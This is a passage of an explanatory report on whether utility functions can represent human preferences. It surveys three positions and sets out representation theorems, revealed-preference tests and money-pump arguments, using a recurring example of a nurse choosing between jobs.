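# Can human preferences be represented by utility functions? Three positions and their arguments

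## The question and the three answers

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Economists use utility functions to predict what people will buy, decision theorists use them to say what a rational person should choose, and many AI researchers assume something like them when they build systems that learn what people want. All of this work depends on the assumption that numbers can represent human preferences. Critics dispute that assumption on mathematical, psychological and moral grounds, and the debate is hard to follow because people on different sides mean different things by "utility" and "represent".

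An example helps distinguish the meanings. A nurse with an ailing parent can stay nearby at her current pay (S) or move far away for a better-paid job (M). Suppose she stays.

### Preferences and numbers

A preference is a comparative attitude, by which the nurse ranks S above M, below M, or level with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation. Calling the nearby job good does not rank it against another job, and even calling it better for everyone does not report which job the nurse wants.

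If she prefers S, a utility function might assign 2 to S and 1 to M, or 100 and 1, or 7 and −3. Only the order of the numbers matters, so economists call this ordinal utility. Even an ordinal utility function exists only when her preferences meet certain axioms, roughly that she can rank any two options and that her rankings do not run in a circle.

Ordinal numbers leave out how much she prefers one thing to another. Decision theorists get at that with lotteries, which are options that yield different outcomes with stated probabilities. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For a lottery L that yields x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on:

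EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Suppose the nurse's case has a third outcome, F, the faraway job at her present pay, which she likes least. S gets the number 1 and F the number 0 to fix the ends of the scale. She then chooses between M for certain and a lottery that gives her S with probability p and F otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and M when p is close to 0, and at some point in between she is indifferent. If that point is p = 0.6, then M has a utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

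The gap between S and M is now 0.4 and the gap between M and F is 0.6. Stretching and shifting the scale so that the three outcomes get 120, 80 and 20 changes the gaps to 40 and 60, but their ratio is still two to three. Utility is cardinal when the ratios of the gaps are meaningful, as well as the order of the outcomes. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but if one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit.

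Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces the method to Blaise Pascal, who valued a gamble at its average payout in money. Consider a lottery that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds fifty cents to the average, so Pascal's rule gives the ticket infinite value, yet hardly anyone would pay much for it. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people should instead average the satisfaction money brings, which he assumed grows with the logarithm of a person's wealth. By his formula, the ticket is worth $2 to someone who owns nothing else.

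Bernoulli assumed one formula for everybody. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern started instead with a person's own preferences among lotteries. They proved that if those preferences satisfy a short list of axioms, there is a utility function such that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. The function can be derived from the preferences without asking anyone to measure their satisfaction by introspection.

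### Utility, wellbeing and utilitarianism

"Utility" also has an older meaning that is still in use. *Utility* (Broome 1991) quotes Jeremy Bentham's definition of it as the tendency of a thing to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness, or to prevent their opposites. Economists long held a similar view, on which people pursued pleasure and preferring S to M just meant getting more pleasure from S. Around 1900 Irving Fisher and Vilfredo Pareto attacked this view on methodological grounds. Pareto pointed out that nobody had an accurate way to measure amounts of pleasure, and he concluded that social scientists should stick to rankings. Since then, economists have mostly treated preference as the basic notion and utility as a numerical summary of it.

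Broome objects in *Lessons from economics* that economists kept using the word "utility" for both the value of a function that represents someone's preferences and how well that person's life is going. Nothing in von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof connects the two. Anyone who treats expected-utility numbers as a measure of wellbeing assumes that risk to a person's wellbeing is neither good nor bad in itself. On that assumption, a certain hour of something she enjoys would have to be exactly as good for her as an even chance of two hours or none, but the certain hour is plausibly better.

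Kenneth Arrow made a related point in 1951, which the nurse's numbers illustrate. If we square them, so that S, M and F get 1, 0.36 and 0, and describe her as maximising the expected value of the square root of these new numbers, the predictions about her choices do not change. But the step from F to M is larger than the step from M to S on the old scale (0.6 against 0.4) and smaller on the new one (0.36 against 0.64). So without some further assumption, we cannot infer from her choices among lotteries whether the raise or the parent makes the bigger difference to her life.

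Utilitarianism, the moral theory that the value of a state of affairs is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, is even further from the utility view. The utility view concerns the structure of one person's preferences, so someone can accept it while denying that anybody may trade the nurse's wellbeing against her neighbour's. The utility view doesn't make the nurse selfish either, since her utility function can rank S first entirely because of her concern for her parent.

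People still conflate the two. Roff (2020) argues in *Expected Utilitarianism* that an AI system trained by reinforcement learning, which teaches it to collect as much numerical reward as it can, is akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian, because both choose whichever act they expect to produce the most of some quantity. They are alike only in that they maximise something. Utilitarianism is a moral theory because it tells people to maximise the welfare of everyone affected, whereas a reward signal can measure anything its designer chooses.

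### What "faithful" can mean

Someone who says a utility function faithfully represents the nurse may mean only that it reproduces her choices. For a single choice, this is trivially easy to do by giving S a 1 and M a 0. The claim becomes substantial when one fixed set of numbers has to fit many choices, including ones she has not made yet. Many economists want a utility function only to reproduce choices. Friedman writes in *The Ambiguity of "Utility"* that an economist's utility function describes how you will act, not how you should act.

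A more ambitious claim is that the function describes how she decides. Perhaps she weighed the salary against the daily visits and decided the visits mattered more. Or perhaps she promised her parent years ago that she would stay, and never compared salaries. A function that ranks S highest fits her choice in both cases, but it is wrong about how she decided in the second. Her choices alone may not show which case is true, so evidence about how she thinks becomes relevant.

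Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about which of these claims decision theory should make. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, reports that philosophers typically treat utilities as psychologically real, while economists typically treat them only as representations of preference. He favours the psychological reading for describing people and the economists' reading for saying what they ought to do. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, sides with the economists, arguing that even someone who wants to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires should read the preferences in the models as patterns of choice.

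Another claim is that the function measures what she values. If S gets 1 and M gets 0.6, those numbers would record how much her parent matters to her compared with the money. Even a perfect fit to her choices would not establish this, as Arrow's squared scale shows. Duty adds another difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the economist Amartya Sen, notes that people's preferences reflect concern for others, ideas of justice and commitments to traditions or moral principles, as well as their own good. The nurse may stay because she thinks she owes it to her parent, and be less happy than she would have been in the city. A number that tracks her choice would then mismeasure her welfare, though it might still track what she cares about.

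"Preference" is ambiguous in the same way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critique of how AI researchers model human values, lists three meanings: a disposition to choose one option, a liking for it, and a judgement that it is better all things considered. The nurse could be disposed to choose S, like M more, and judge S to be better. Anyone who assigns a number to her preference has to say which of these it measures.

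Much of the dispute comes from confusing the claims with one another. An economist can fit a utility function to the nurse's choices without showing what her parent means to her. That function may also predict her choices well even if a psychologist finds that she followed a rule of thumb.

### The three positions

This report organizes the arguments into three positions. These are not established schools, and many writers fit more than one position or fit none exactly.

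**The moral objection** is that describing human behaviour as utility maximisation is morally wrong. On this view, putting the nurse's parent and her salary on one scale treats the parent as something with an exchange rate, whatever the numbers are. The objection draws on the idea that some values are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common measure for trading one against another. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is a leading source for this idea. Incommensurability alone shows only that the single scale is inaccurate, so the claim that using it is morally wrong depends on a further premise about what love or respect requires.

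Wilber (2004) makes a broader complaint from inside economics. In *Teaching Economics As If Ethics Mattered*, he describes how he could not accept the values he found embedded in economic theory, above all its elevation of self-interest and its neglect of how income is distributed. He is criticizing a whole style of economics, and the utility function only indirectly. A standard reply to the point about self-interest is to include moral motives in the function, and Isaac defends such "extended" utility representations in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*. This reply accommodates the nurse's moral motives, since her function can include her parent's comfort and her own promise. But it doesn't address the objection that the promise is now on the same scale as the pay.

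The moral objection rests on moral argument, so predictive success does not count against it. An objector can accept that a utility function predicts everything the nurse will ever do and still think it is wrong to see her in terms of one.

**The complexity view** holds that describing people with utility functions is permissible, but that human preferences are too complex for the functions to capture. Kaj Sotala puts a mild version in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong. He accepts that an "insanely complex" utility function could in principle model a person's preferences. But a person can be modeled in endlessly many ways, and he asks which is the most useful and which introduces the fewest misleading assumptions. He thinks utility functions suit AI design, where the designer wants stable and predictable preferences. For the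 nurse, the function might have to include her parent's health that month, how the offer reached her, what her sister said about it and how tired she was. With all that included, it may be no easier to use than a plain description of her life.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold a stronger version. They argue that utility functions are at best approximate representations of human preferences, because people sometimes neither prefer one of two options nor are indifferent between them. In their example, which is close to the nurse's, a person can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to one with material security and no political freedom. If the nurse has no preference between S and M and is not indifferent either, adding detail to the function will not help. Any number assigned to M will be higher than, lower than, or equal to the number for S, which would wrongly imply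 that she prefers M, prefers S, or is indifferent. The fact that she ends up staying does not refute this, since people have to do something even when they have no preference.

The complexity view therefore includes two claims that need different evidence. Sotala's is that a utility function exists but is unmanageable. The stronger claim is that no exact utility function exists. How well simple models predict people is relevant mainly to Sotala's claim. Testing the stronger one requires experiments that can distinguish a missing preference between two options from a judgment that they are equally good.

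**The utility view** is that utility functions are the right mathematical and ethical model of preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who reject it, divide it into a descriptive claim, that people approximately maximise a utility function, and a normative claim, that being rational means maximising expected utility. The economist John Harsanyi held an ambitious form of the view. In passages that Broome quotes, he argues that von Neumann–Morgenstern functions belong in ethics because, in his view, they show how much "subjective importance" a person gives to the things she needs or cares about. This is a claim about what people value, but the functions are derived from choices under risk. Broome objects that Harsanyi gets from one to the other only by relying on the word "utility". The objection seems right about this argument, though Broome adds that Harsanyi's own work contained a much better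 one that he did not use here.

A more modest defence appears among the comments on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a forum post about AI safety. The commenter concedes that people are not perfect utility maximisers and presents utility theory as an account of what a person can coherently value. He suggests that no one can fully satisfy inconsistent preferences anyway, so arguably little is lost by replacing them with a consistent approximation. This position rests mainly on proofs and on arguments that people who violate the axioms will accept trades that leave them worse off. Its supporters would take the nurse's staying as evidence that she ranks S above M. If she would pay to switch to M next week and pay again to switch back the week after, with nothing else changed, they would consider that a mistake rather than a sign that her preferences are more complex.

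Some well-known thinkers combine these positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, holds that human values are very complex and still speaks of utility functions. The two are compatible because he has in mind people's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what they would want if they knew more and had longer to think. He proposed that an AI system should aim at this. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* distinguishes the hypothesis that utility functions usefully model people as they are from the hypothesis that, with enough time and resources for reflection, a person's values would converge on some utility function. One can doubt the first and believe the second. The nurse's present wishes might fit no utility function, while the wishes she would reach after long reflection fit one, possibly an enormous one.

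Arrow agreed with the utility view on the mathematics but not on the ethics. He thought the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem was very useful for describing how people behave when outcomes are uncertain, but he denied that it had anything to do with welfare.

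## Mathematical proof: which preferences have a utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is conditional, so Arrow could accept their mathematics and reject the ethics that others drew from it. It is a representation theorem, a proof that a utility function can describe any preferences that meet stated axioms. We need experiments to find out whether people's preferences meet the axioms, and philosophical argument to decide whether they should. The proofs establish which kinds of preferences have a utility function and how much the function's numbers mean.

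### Finitely many options

Write X ≽ Y when a person ranks X at least as high as Y. *Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (2025), a paper on the theory of exchange, gives the standard definition. A function u represents her preferences if, for every pair of options,

X ≽ Y exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y).

Two requirements follow. Any two numbers can be compared, so the nurse's preferences must be complete: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both if she is indifferent between them. The order of numbers has no cycles, so her preferences must be transitive: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. If she preferred S to M, M to some third job, and the third job to S, the number for S would have to be higher than itself.

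With finitely many options, these two axioms are also sufficient, because we can set each option's utility to the number of options it ranks at least as high as, including itself. For example, the nurse might have a fourth possible outcome, B, in which the hospital near her parent matches the faraway salary. She ranks B first, then S (nearby at her current pay), then M (far away for more money), then F (far away at her current pay). B ranks at least as high as all four, so its utility is 4, and S, M and F get 3, 2 and 1.

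Counting always works. If X ≽ Y, then by transitivity X ranks at least as high as every option counted for Y, so X's count is at least as large. If X does not rank at least as high as Y, then Y ≽ X by completeness, so Y's count includes everything in X's count. It also includes Y itself, which X's count leaves out, so Y gets a strictly higher number. The same method works for an infinite list of options if the first counts for 1/2, the second for 1/4, the third for 1/8 and so on, which keeps every total finite.

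The proof doesn't require preferences to be simple. There could be a billion options, each specifying the parent's health, the sister's opinion and the weather. So if a person's preferences are complete and transitive, Sotala's "insanely complex" utility function exists, and anyone who holds the stronger complexity view, that no exact function exists, has to deny one of these axioms. But the function constructed in the proof is only a table with one entry per option, so proving that it exists doesn't resolve Sotala's doubt about whether it is useful.

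### A good that always comes first

Suppose the nurse is comparing jobs that differ only in the hours a week she can spend with her parent and in pay, both of which can take any value on a continuous scale. She always prefers the job that gives her more time with her parent, however small the difference and whatever the pay, and she compares pay only when the time is equal. Economists call such preferences lexicographic, because a dictionary orders words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. Her preferences are complete and transitive, but no utility function can represent them.

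The proof starts with two jobs that offer the same number of hours, one badly paid and one well paid. A utility function would have to give the well-paid job a higher number, which leaves an interval between the two numbers. Every other number of hours has such an interval too, and the intervals never overlap, because the badly paid job with more hours always ranks above the well-paid job with fewer. Every interval on the number line contains a fraction, so each number of hours would need a fraction of its own. But all the fractions can be listed in a sequence, and Georg Cantor proved that no sequence can include every point on a continuous scale. There are therefore too few fractions for each number of hours to have its own, so no utility function can represent these preferences.

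Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, complained that finance textbooks, such as Fama and Miller's, treated completeness and transitivity as sufficient for a utility function to exist. This nurse's preferences can be represented by a list of numbers instead of a single number, with hours first, then pay, and the lists compared in dictionary order. But Varma points out that for some complete and transitive preferences, even an infinite sequence of numbers is not enough.

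In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu identified a condition that excludes such cases. Preferences are continuous if, whenever a person prefers X to Y, she also prefers anything close enough to X to anything close enough to Y. The lexicographic nurse violates this condition. She prefers a well-paid job with ten hours to a badly paid job with ten hours, but her preference flips if the first job has one second less. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) summarises Debreu's theorem, which gives conditions under which a continuous utility function exists. For bundles of goods in continuous quantities, completeness, transitivity and continuity suffice. Continuity isn't necessary for a utility function to exist, since some preferences with sudden jumps can have a utility function that jumps too.

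Continuity has a consequence for ethics. If a raise makes a job better, continuity requires that the same raise also make up for some sufficiently small loss of the nurse's time with her parent. Her preferences violate continuity if no amount of money makes up for losing even one second. This gives the moral objection, which denies that the parent has an exchange rate, less support than it seems to, because the lexicographic nurse can still rank every pair of jobs by always putting time with her parent before money. Such a priority is different from incommensurability, which means that the values lack a common measure.

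The counterexample also depends on infinitely fine distinctions. If time with the parent comes in whole minutes, the nurse's preferences do have a utility function, for instance

u = minutes + pay / (pay + 1).

The second term is always less than 1, so one extra minute beats any salary. No real record of choices could distinguish this nurse from one whose scale is continuous. Separability, the axiom that excludes the lexicographic case, requires a sequence of options such that, whenever a person prefers X to Y, some option in the sequence ranks no higher than X and no lower than Y. *The Model Theory of Falsification* (2022) proves more generally that no observation can refute separability, and that adding it to a theory of choice doesn't change the theory's observable consequences. The paper therefore calls the axiom "empirically harmless." Observing a circle of preferences, by contrast,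 can refute the claim that a person's preferences have no circles.

### Building a scale from lotteries

Counting options yields only an ordinal function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern obtained a cardinal one by applying four axioms to preferences among lotteries. The notation pX + (1 − p)Z means a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
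- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Continuity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, there is some probability p at which Y is level with pX + (1 − p)Z.
- Independence: X ≽ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z, for every lottery Z and every p between 0 and 1.

Independence means that if a coin toss gives F on tails whatever the nurse does, her choice between S and M on heads should depend only on whether she prefers S to M. The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that she always ranks lotteries by the expected value of u.

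The proof builds the function by the same method that gave M a value of 0.6, but the nurse's best outcome is now B, which gets 1. Her worst outcome, F, still gets 0. By continuity, the nurse ranks S level with some lottery between B and F. If that lottery gives a 70% chance of B, S gets 0.7. M was level with a 60% chance of S, so it now gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

Now take a lottery that gives her S or F with equal chances. She is indifferent between S and a 70% chance of B, so by independence she doesn't mind if we replace S with that chance in the lottery. She then has a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of B and gets F otherwise, so the lottery's utility is 0.35. The same substitution turns any lottery over her four outcomes into a lottery between B and F, and the resulting chance of B is always the original lottery's expected utility.

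The last step is to show that she prefers whichever lottery has the higher chance of B. Suppose one lottery gives a 70% chance of B, another gives a 60% chance, and both give F otherwise. They share 60 points of probability on B and 30 on F. The remaining ten points lead to B in the first lottery and F in the second. She prefers B to F, so by independence she prefers the first lottery. Ranking lotteries by expected utility is therefore the same as ranking them by the chance of B that she considers equally good.

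By the theorem, a few indifference points determine her ranking of infinitely many lotteries. For example, M has a utility of 0.42 and an even chance of S or F has an expected utility of 0.35, so she must prefer getting M for certain, even though nobody asked her to compare the two.

The substitution step reduces a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries to its overall odds. But a nurse who dreads suspense might reasonably care how many draws she has to sit through, and von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that their axioms could not accommodate a specific pleasure or displeasure in gambling. They also remarked that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expected value one may legitimately calculate, so the 0.7 is an indifference point rather than an amount of satisfaction.

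Lexicographic preferences can violate continuity with only three outcomes, so this example needs no continuous scale of hours. Suppose the nurse would like a raise but would not accept any risk, however tiny, of her parent dying alone in exchange for one. Continuity requires some probability at which she is indifferent between her present life and a gamble between the raise and the lonely death. There is none, because she prefers her present life unless the raise is certain, and then she prefers the raise. For ordinary expected utility to fit her preferences, the death would need an infinitely low utility.

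Two other approaches can still represent the nurse's preferences. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* derives a list of utilities for each lottery, with expected values compared in dictionary order. The nurse would first minimise the chance of the death and consider pay only when those chances were equal. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) uses a number system that contains infinite numbers, so a good such as religious salvation can be worth infinitely more than an apple. Both approaches keep much of the mathematics of expected utility but give up the single scale of ordinary numbers. A defender of the utility view who adopted either one could no longer claim that every good trades against every other at some finite rate.

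### What the numbers leave open

If we replace each of the nurse's utilities u with 10 + 20u, then B, S, M and F get 30, 24, 18.4 and 10. The even chance of S or F now has an expected utility of half of 24 plus half of 10, which is 17, still below M's 18.4. Every other ranking of lotteries stays the same, so the new numbers represent her preferences as well as the old ones. The same is true of a + bu for any a and any positive b.

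But if we square the numbers, as Arrow did, the even chance of S or F averages 0.245 and M gets about 0.18. This puts the two in the wrong order unless we also change the rule for combining the numbers.

The theorem therefore does not support statements about how many times better one outcome is than another. S has about 1.67 times the utility of M on the first scale, but about 1.3 times on the second. The zero point is also arbitrary. F was assigned zero because it was the worst of the four outcomes, and this does not mean she considers it worthless. *Surreal Decisions* makes the same point about infinite utilities. If the apple has utility 1 and salvation has utility ω, an infinite number, then assigning them ω and ω² would represent the preferences equally well.

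Comparisons between people are the hardest to justify. If her neighbour has a utility function on a scale from 0 to 1 and we add his numbers to hers, replacing her function u with 10 + 20u multiplies her weight in the total by twenty. Their preferences do not determine which scale is fair, so a utilitarian who wants to add their utilities needs a further argument.

### Preferences with gaps

Even von Neumann and Morgenstern, who introduced the completeness axiom, had doubts about it. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes them calling it "very dubious" whether treating the axiom as valid was an appropriate idealisation. The paper also quotes the mathematician Robert Aumann, who thought all the axioms implausible as descriptions of people but found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

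Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory for people who cannot compare every pair of options. His utility functions give X a higher number than Y if the nurse prefers X to Y, but a higher number does not show that she has a preference. In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated and needed either a stronger continuity condition or a preference order defined by finitely many functions.

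A single one-way function does not show which pairs of options a person leaves unranked. A set of functions can show this if one option ranks above another only when all the functions agree. Suppose two utility functions represent the nurse's preferences, with u₁ giving more weight to her parent and u₂ giving more weight to money. S⁺ is the nearby job with a small raise.

| | B | S⁺ | S | M | F |
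|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0 |
| u₂ | 1 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

Both functions rank B highest and F lowest, so she prefers B to every other option and every other option to F. They rank S and M differently, so she has no preference between those two. She isn't indifferent either. If she were, the small raise would make her prefer S⁺ to M, but the functions rank that pair differently too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' example of the would-be emigrant has the same structure, and no single number can be right for it.

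The set still has definite implications for her preferences. A lottery with a 45% chance of B and a 55% chance of F has an expected utility of 0.45 under both functions. S has a higher expected utility than the lottery under both, so she prefers S. M has a lower expected utility than the lottery under u₁ but a higher one under u₂, so she has no preference between M and the lottery.

In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that this is the general form of such preferences. In Leonetti's statement of their theorem, if preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a continuity condition, and rank every lottery level with itself, then there is a set U of utility functions such that

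X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y for every u in U.

The set is also essentially unique. Their theorem allows infinitely many outcomes of a well-behaved kind. They left open whether an analogous result holds for lotteries with finitely many possible prizes drawn from any collection of outcomes. Leonetti answers that it does if one can list the outcomes in a sequence, but can fail otherwise. McCarthy and colleagues find similar failures in a more abstract setting and propose an extra axiom that prevents them. They also trace the idea back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who envisioned something like it without developing it. Truman Bewley gave an explicit version in 1986, and Ok introduced the general concept in 2002.

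The functions in the set can be interpreted in different ways. Leonetti mentions a person who is unsure about her own future tastes, a society that ranks policies only when every member agrees, and a car buyer weighing price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. The theorem confirms the stronger complexity view that someone with gaps in her preferences has no single exact utility function, but it also shows that a set of utility functions may still describe her preferences exactly. That description doesn't predict what she will do when the functions rank her options differently. It also does little to answer the moral objection, since each function still puts the parent and the salary on one scale.

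### Whether any behaviour has a utility function

The axioms can be weakened further and still yield something that can be called a utility representation. Leonetti drops transitivity and continuity as well, keeping only independence and the requirement that every lottery ranks equal to itself. Preferences are then represented by a family of sets of functions, and X ranks at least as high as Y when every set contains at least one function that ranks them that way. With three functions, grouped into every possible pair, this amounts to majority voting, which can produce cycles. *Great Expectations. Part II* generalises the notion of expected utility and proves that every decision rule that meets one mild condition on how it treats utilities fits the generalised form. If "utility function" can mean any of these things, we learn little from the fact that people have one.

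Even a single ordinary function can fit any behavior if the person fitting it has enough freedom. They can wait until the nurse has acted, then assign 1 to what she chose and 0 to every alternative. They can assign every option the same number, so that whatever she does is as good as anything else. They can also redescribe the options. Suppose she pays to move from S to M, and a week later pays to move back. No fixed ranking of S and M fits both moves. But if "S after a week away" is a different option from "S", she has not contradicted herself, and a function can rank her return above staying in the city.

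Hodgson (2025), in *Altruism and morality*, argues that utility maximisation is unfalsifiable because nobody can observe utility. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject low ones. The economist Herbert Gintis took such results as evidence that people don't maximise monetary payoffs, but he kept utility maximisation by letting their preferences include other people's outcomes. Hodgson thinks utility maximisation can always be defended by adding to people's preferences in this way. If a person picks an option worth $4 over one worth $5, we can suppose that the first has some hidden attraction, such as the pleasure of losing or of watching someone else win.

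Hodgson argues that nobody can establish inconsistency from behaviour alone, which undercuts the defence that inconsistent choices would refute the theory. A diner who orders steak one day and fish the next may have found the steak disappointing, or seen a report about mad cow disease. The occasions differ, so the choices needn't conflict. He therefore objects that the theory's apparent success at fitting behaviour is no evidence for it. He does not call the theory a tautology, because it might be false that people maximise anything, and he does not think being unfalsifiable is enough to make a theory useless.

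He is right that people can always be said to maximise some utility function or other. The claim becomes testable when the theorist fixes the options in advance and restricts the function. For example, a shopper buys one loaf of bread and two boxes of fruit for $5 in a week when a loaf costs $1 and a box costs $2. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys two loaves and one box, also for $5. Each week she could have bought the other week's basket for $4 and had a dollar left for more food. If her tastes have not changed and she always prefers more food to less, she must rank each basket above the other, which no utility function can represent.

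Economists have turned this into a general test, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) sets out Sydney Afriat's theorem behind it: a finite record of purchases passes the test exactly when it fits some utility function in which more is always better. Without the requirement that more is better, a constant function would fit any record. If any such function fits the record, so does one that is also continuous and has diminishing returns. Purchases therefore cannot refute continuity or diminishing returns separately.

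Lotteries work similarly. The nurse may have revealed that she is indifferent between S and a 70% chance of B, and between M and a 60% chance of S. If she then prefers an even chance of S or F to M, expected utility cannot describe her preferences, provided that S, B, M and F are the same outcomes in every question.

Hodgson anticipates this kind of reply. He argues that the predictions then come from the added assumptions, and he applies this argument to the economist Gary Becker's claimed successes. But the added assumptions alone predict nothing about the shopper, because stable tastes and a liking for more food are compatible with any purchases if she buys at random. They rule out her two baskets only when combined with maximisation. Similarly, Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration fits any motion if one may invent forces freely, but together with the hypothesis that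 no force acts on a particle, it implies that the particle moves in a straight line. *The Model Theory of Falsification* uses the free particle as an example of a highly falsifiable hypothesis. Hodgson is still partly right, because a failed test does not show which assumption to give up. An economist who sees the shopper's two baskets can always conclude that her tastes changed.

Completeness is harder to test than the shopper's consistency, because people have to pick something even when they have no preference. *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (2020) adds that claims about what a person would prefer across all possible pairs of options are not fully falsifiable, since nobody asks her about every pair. That is true, but one circular set of preferences or one violation of independence is enough to refute the claim that she satisfies all the axioms. The paper also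 argues that the theorem should have little bearing on ethics because real people may not obey its assumptions. This doesn't follow if the axioms are meant as a standard for people to meet rather than a description of them.

Redescribing outcomes can also leave a utility function unable to predict choices. If the nurse chooses between S and M every week and her utilities may depend on all her earlier choices, then after ten weeks there are 1,024 possible histories. Each can have its own utility, and her choices in one history don't constrain the utilities in the others. A function this flexible will fit her past choices perfectly but won't predict what she chooses in the eleventh week. So a perfect fit supports the utility view only if the outcomes were few enough, and defined early enough, that the function could have failed to fit.

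A defender can allow some redescriptions and forbid others. It seems fair to count steak as a different option after a report on mad cow disease, and less fair to count steak on Monday and steak on Tuesday as different options. But this depends on judging that disease is a reason to change one's order and the day of the week isn't, and that judgement doesn't follow from any of these theorems.

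## Philosophical argument: whether rational preferences must fit a utility function

Defenders of the utility view who treat the axioms as a standard for people to meet have to explain what is wrong with breaking them. They usually answer that someone who breaks them will, in some situations, pay for something she could have kept for free. Yudkowsky's example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* is a traveller with circular preferences among cities, who therefore wastes a lot of time on taxi rides.

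This kind of argument restricts only the pattern of a person's preferences. Yudkowsky points out that any consistent ordering of pizza toppings avoids the waste, so we can't use logic to decide whether pineapple is better than mushroom. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count this as a limitation of expected utility theory. A man who ranks cruelty above kindness in every situation can still satisfy the axioms.

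### Paying to go in a circle

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives a version of an example from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955). An academic has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 a year (A). He prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), and he prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), because in each case he would give up $500 for the extra prestige. But he prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in salary outweighs the difference in prestige. The dean lets him swap A for C for $20, then C for B for another $20, and then B for A for another $20. He ends up with his original offer and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

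An academic who foresees all the offers can avoid this. He knows that he would make the last swap and end up with A at a cost of $60, which he likes less than C, so he stops once he has C. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The academic can take A immediately for $20. If he declines, the dean will offer him B for nothing, and if he declines that too, he can choose freely between A and C.

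The academic works backwards. At the end he would choose C over A, so declining B means getting C. He prefers B to C, so he would accept B, and declining the first offer therefore means getting B. He prefers A to B enough to pay $20 for it, so he pays. Yet he could have had A for nothing by declining both offers and then choosing A. He knew all this in advance, so his loss isn't due to ignorance or short-sightedness.

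He might resolve at the start to hold out for A. Gustafsson replies that at the final choice he would have to take A while preferring C, which would be irrational if that preference already took into account everything he cared about, including the value of keeping resolutions. If making the resolution changes his preferences, so that he now prefers A to C, the dean can no longer pump him. But then he has given up his cyclic preferences, which the argument was meant to show he should do. Gustafsson gives the same reply to evidence that people don't let anyone pump them indefinitely. If they escape by revising their preferences, they have learned not to have cyclic ones.

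Some critics object that money-pump arguments would also count reasonable preferences as irrational. Suppose a woman who only wants more money receives an endless series of offers. Each one adds to her winnings, but if she accepts them all, she must give everything back and pay a fee. Her preference is hardly irrational, yet each offer looks worth taking. Gustafsson answers that rationality can't require her to accept them all. If she foresaw that she would accept every later offer, she would see that accepting the first one leads to a loss, and she would refuse it. Her preference can therefore still be rational, although this answer leaves open when she should stop accepting offers.

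The case against circular preferences is therefore strong. But avoiding circles is a weaker requirement than having a utility function, because preferences can have gaps without being circular.

### A pump for missing preferences

Suppose the nurse has accepted the faraway job (M) with a £500 signing bonus. She has no preference between that and the nearby job at her current pay (S), and none between S and M without the bonus. A recruiter offers to swap her M plus £500 for S. Her preferences give her no reason to refuse, so she agrees. He then offers to swap S for M without the bonus, and she agrees for the same reason. She ends up back in the faraway job, £500 worse off.

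The nurse's preferences, unlike the academic's, never compel her to do anything. She might keep S, in which case the recruiter has only exchanged one job for another. Gustafsson concedes that the scheme is therefore a poor way to exploit people. She can also refuse the first swap out of caution, since it might leave her with M and no bonus and can't lead to anything she prefers to what she has. Gustafsson argues that rationality requires this caution, then designs a pump that exploits it. In a version for the nurse, the recruiter announces four steps.

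| Step | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | M with a £400 bonus | she goes to step 2 |
| 2 | M with a £300 bonus | she goes to step 3 |
| 3 | S | she goes to step 4 |
| 4 | S, for a fee of £100 | M with the £500 bonus |

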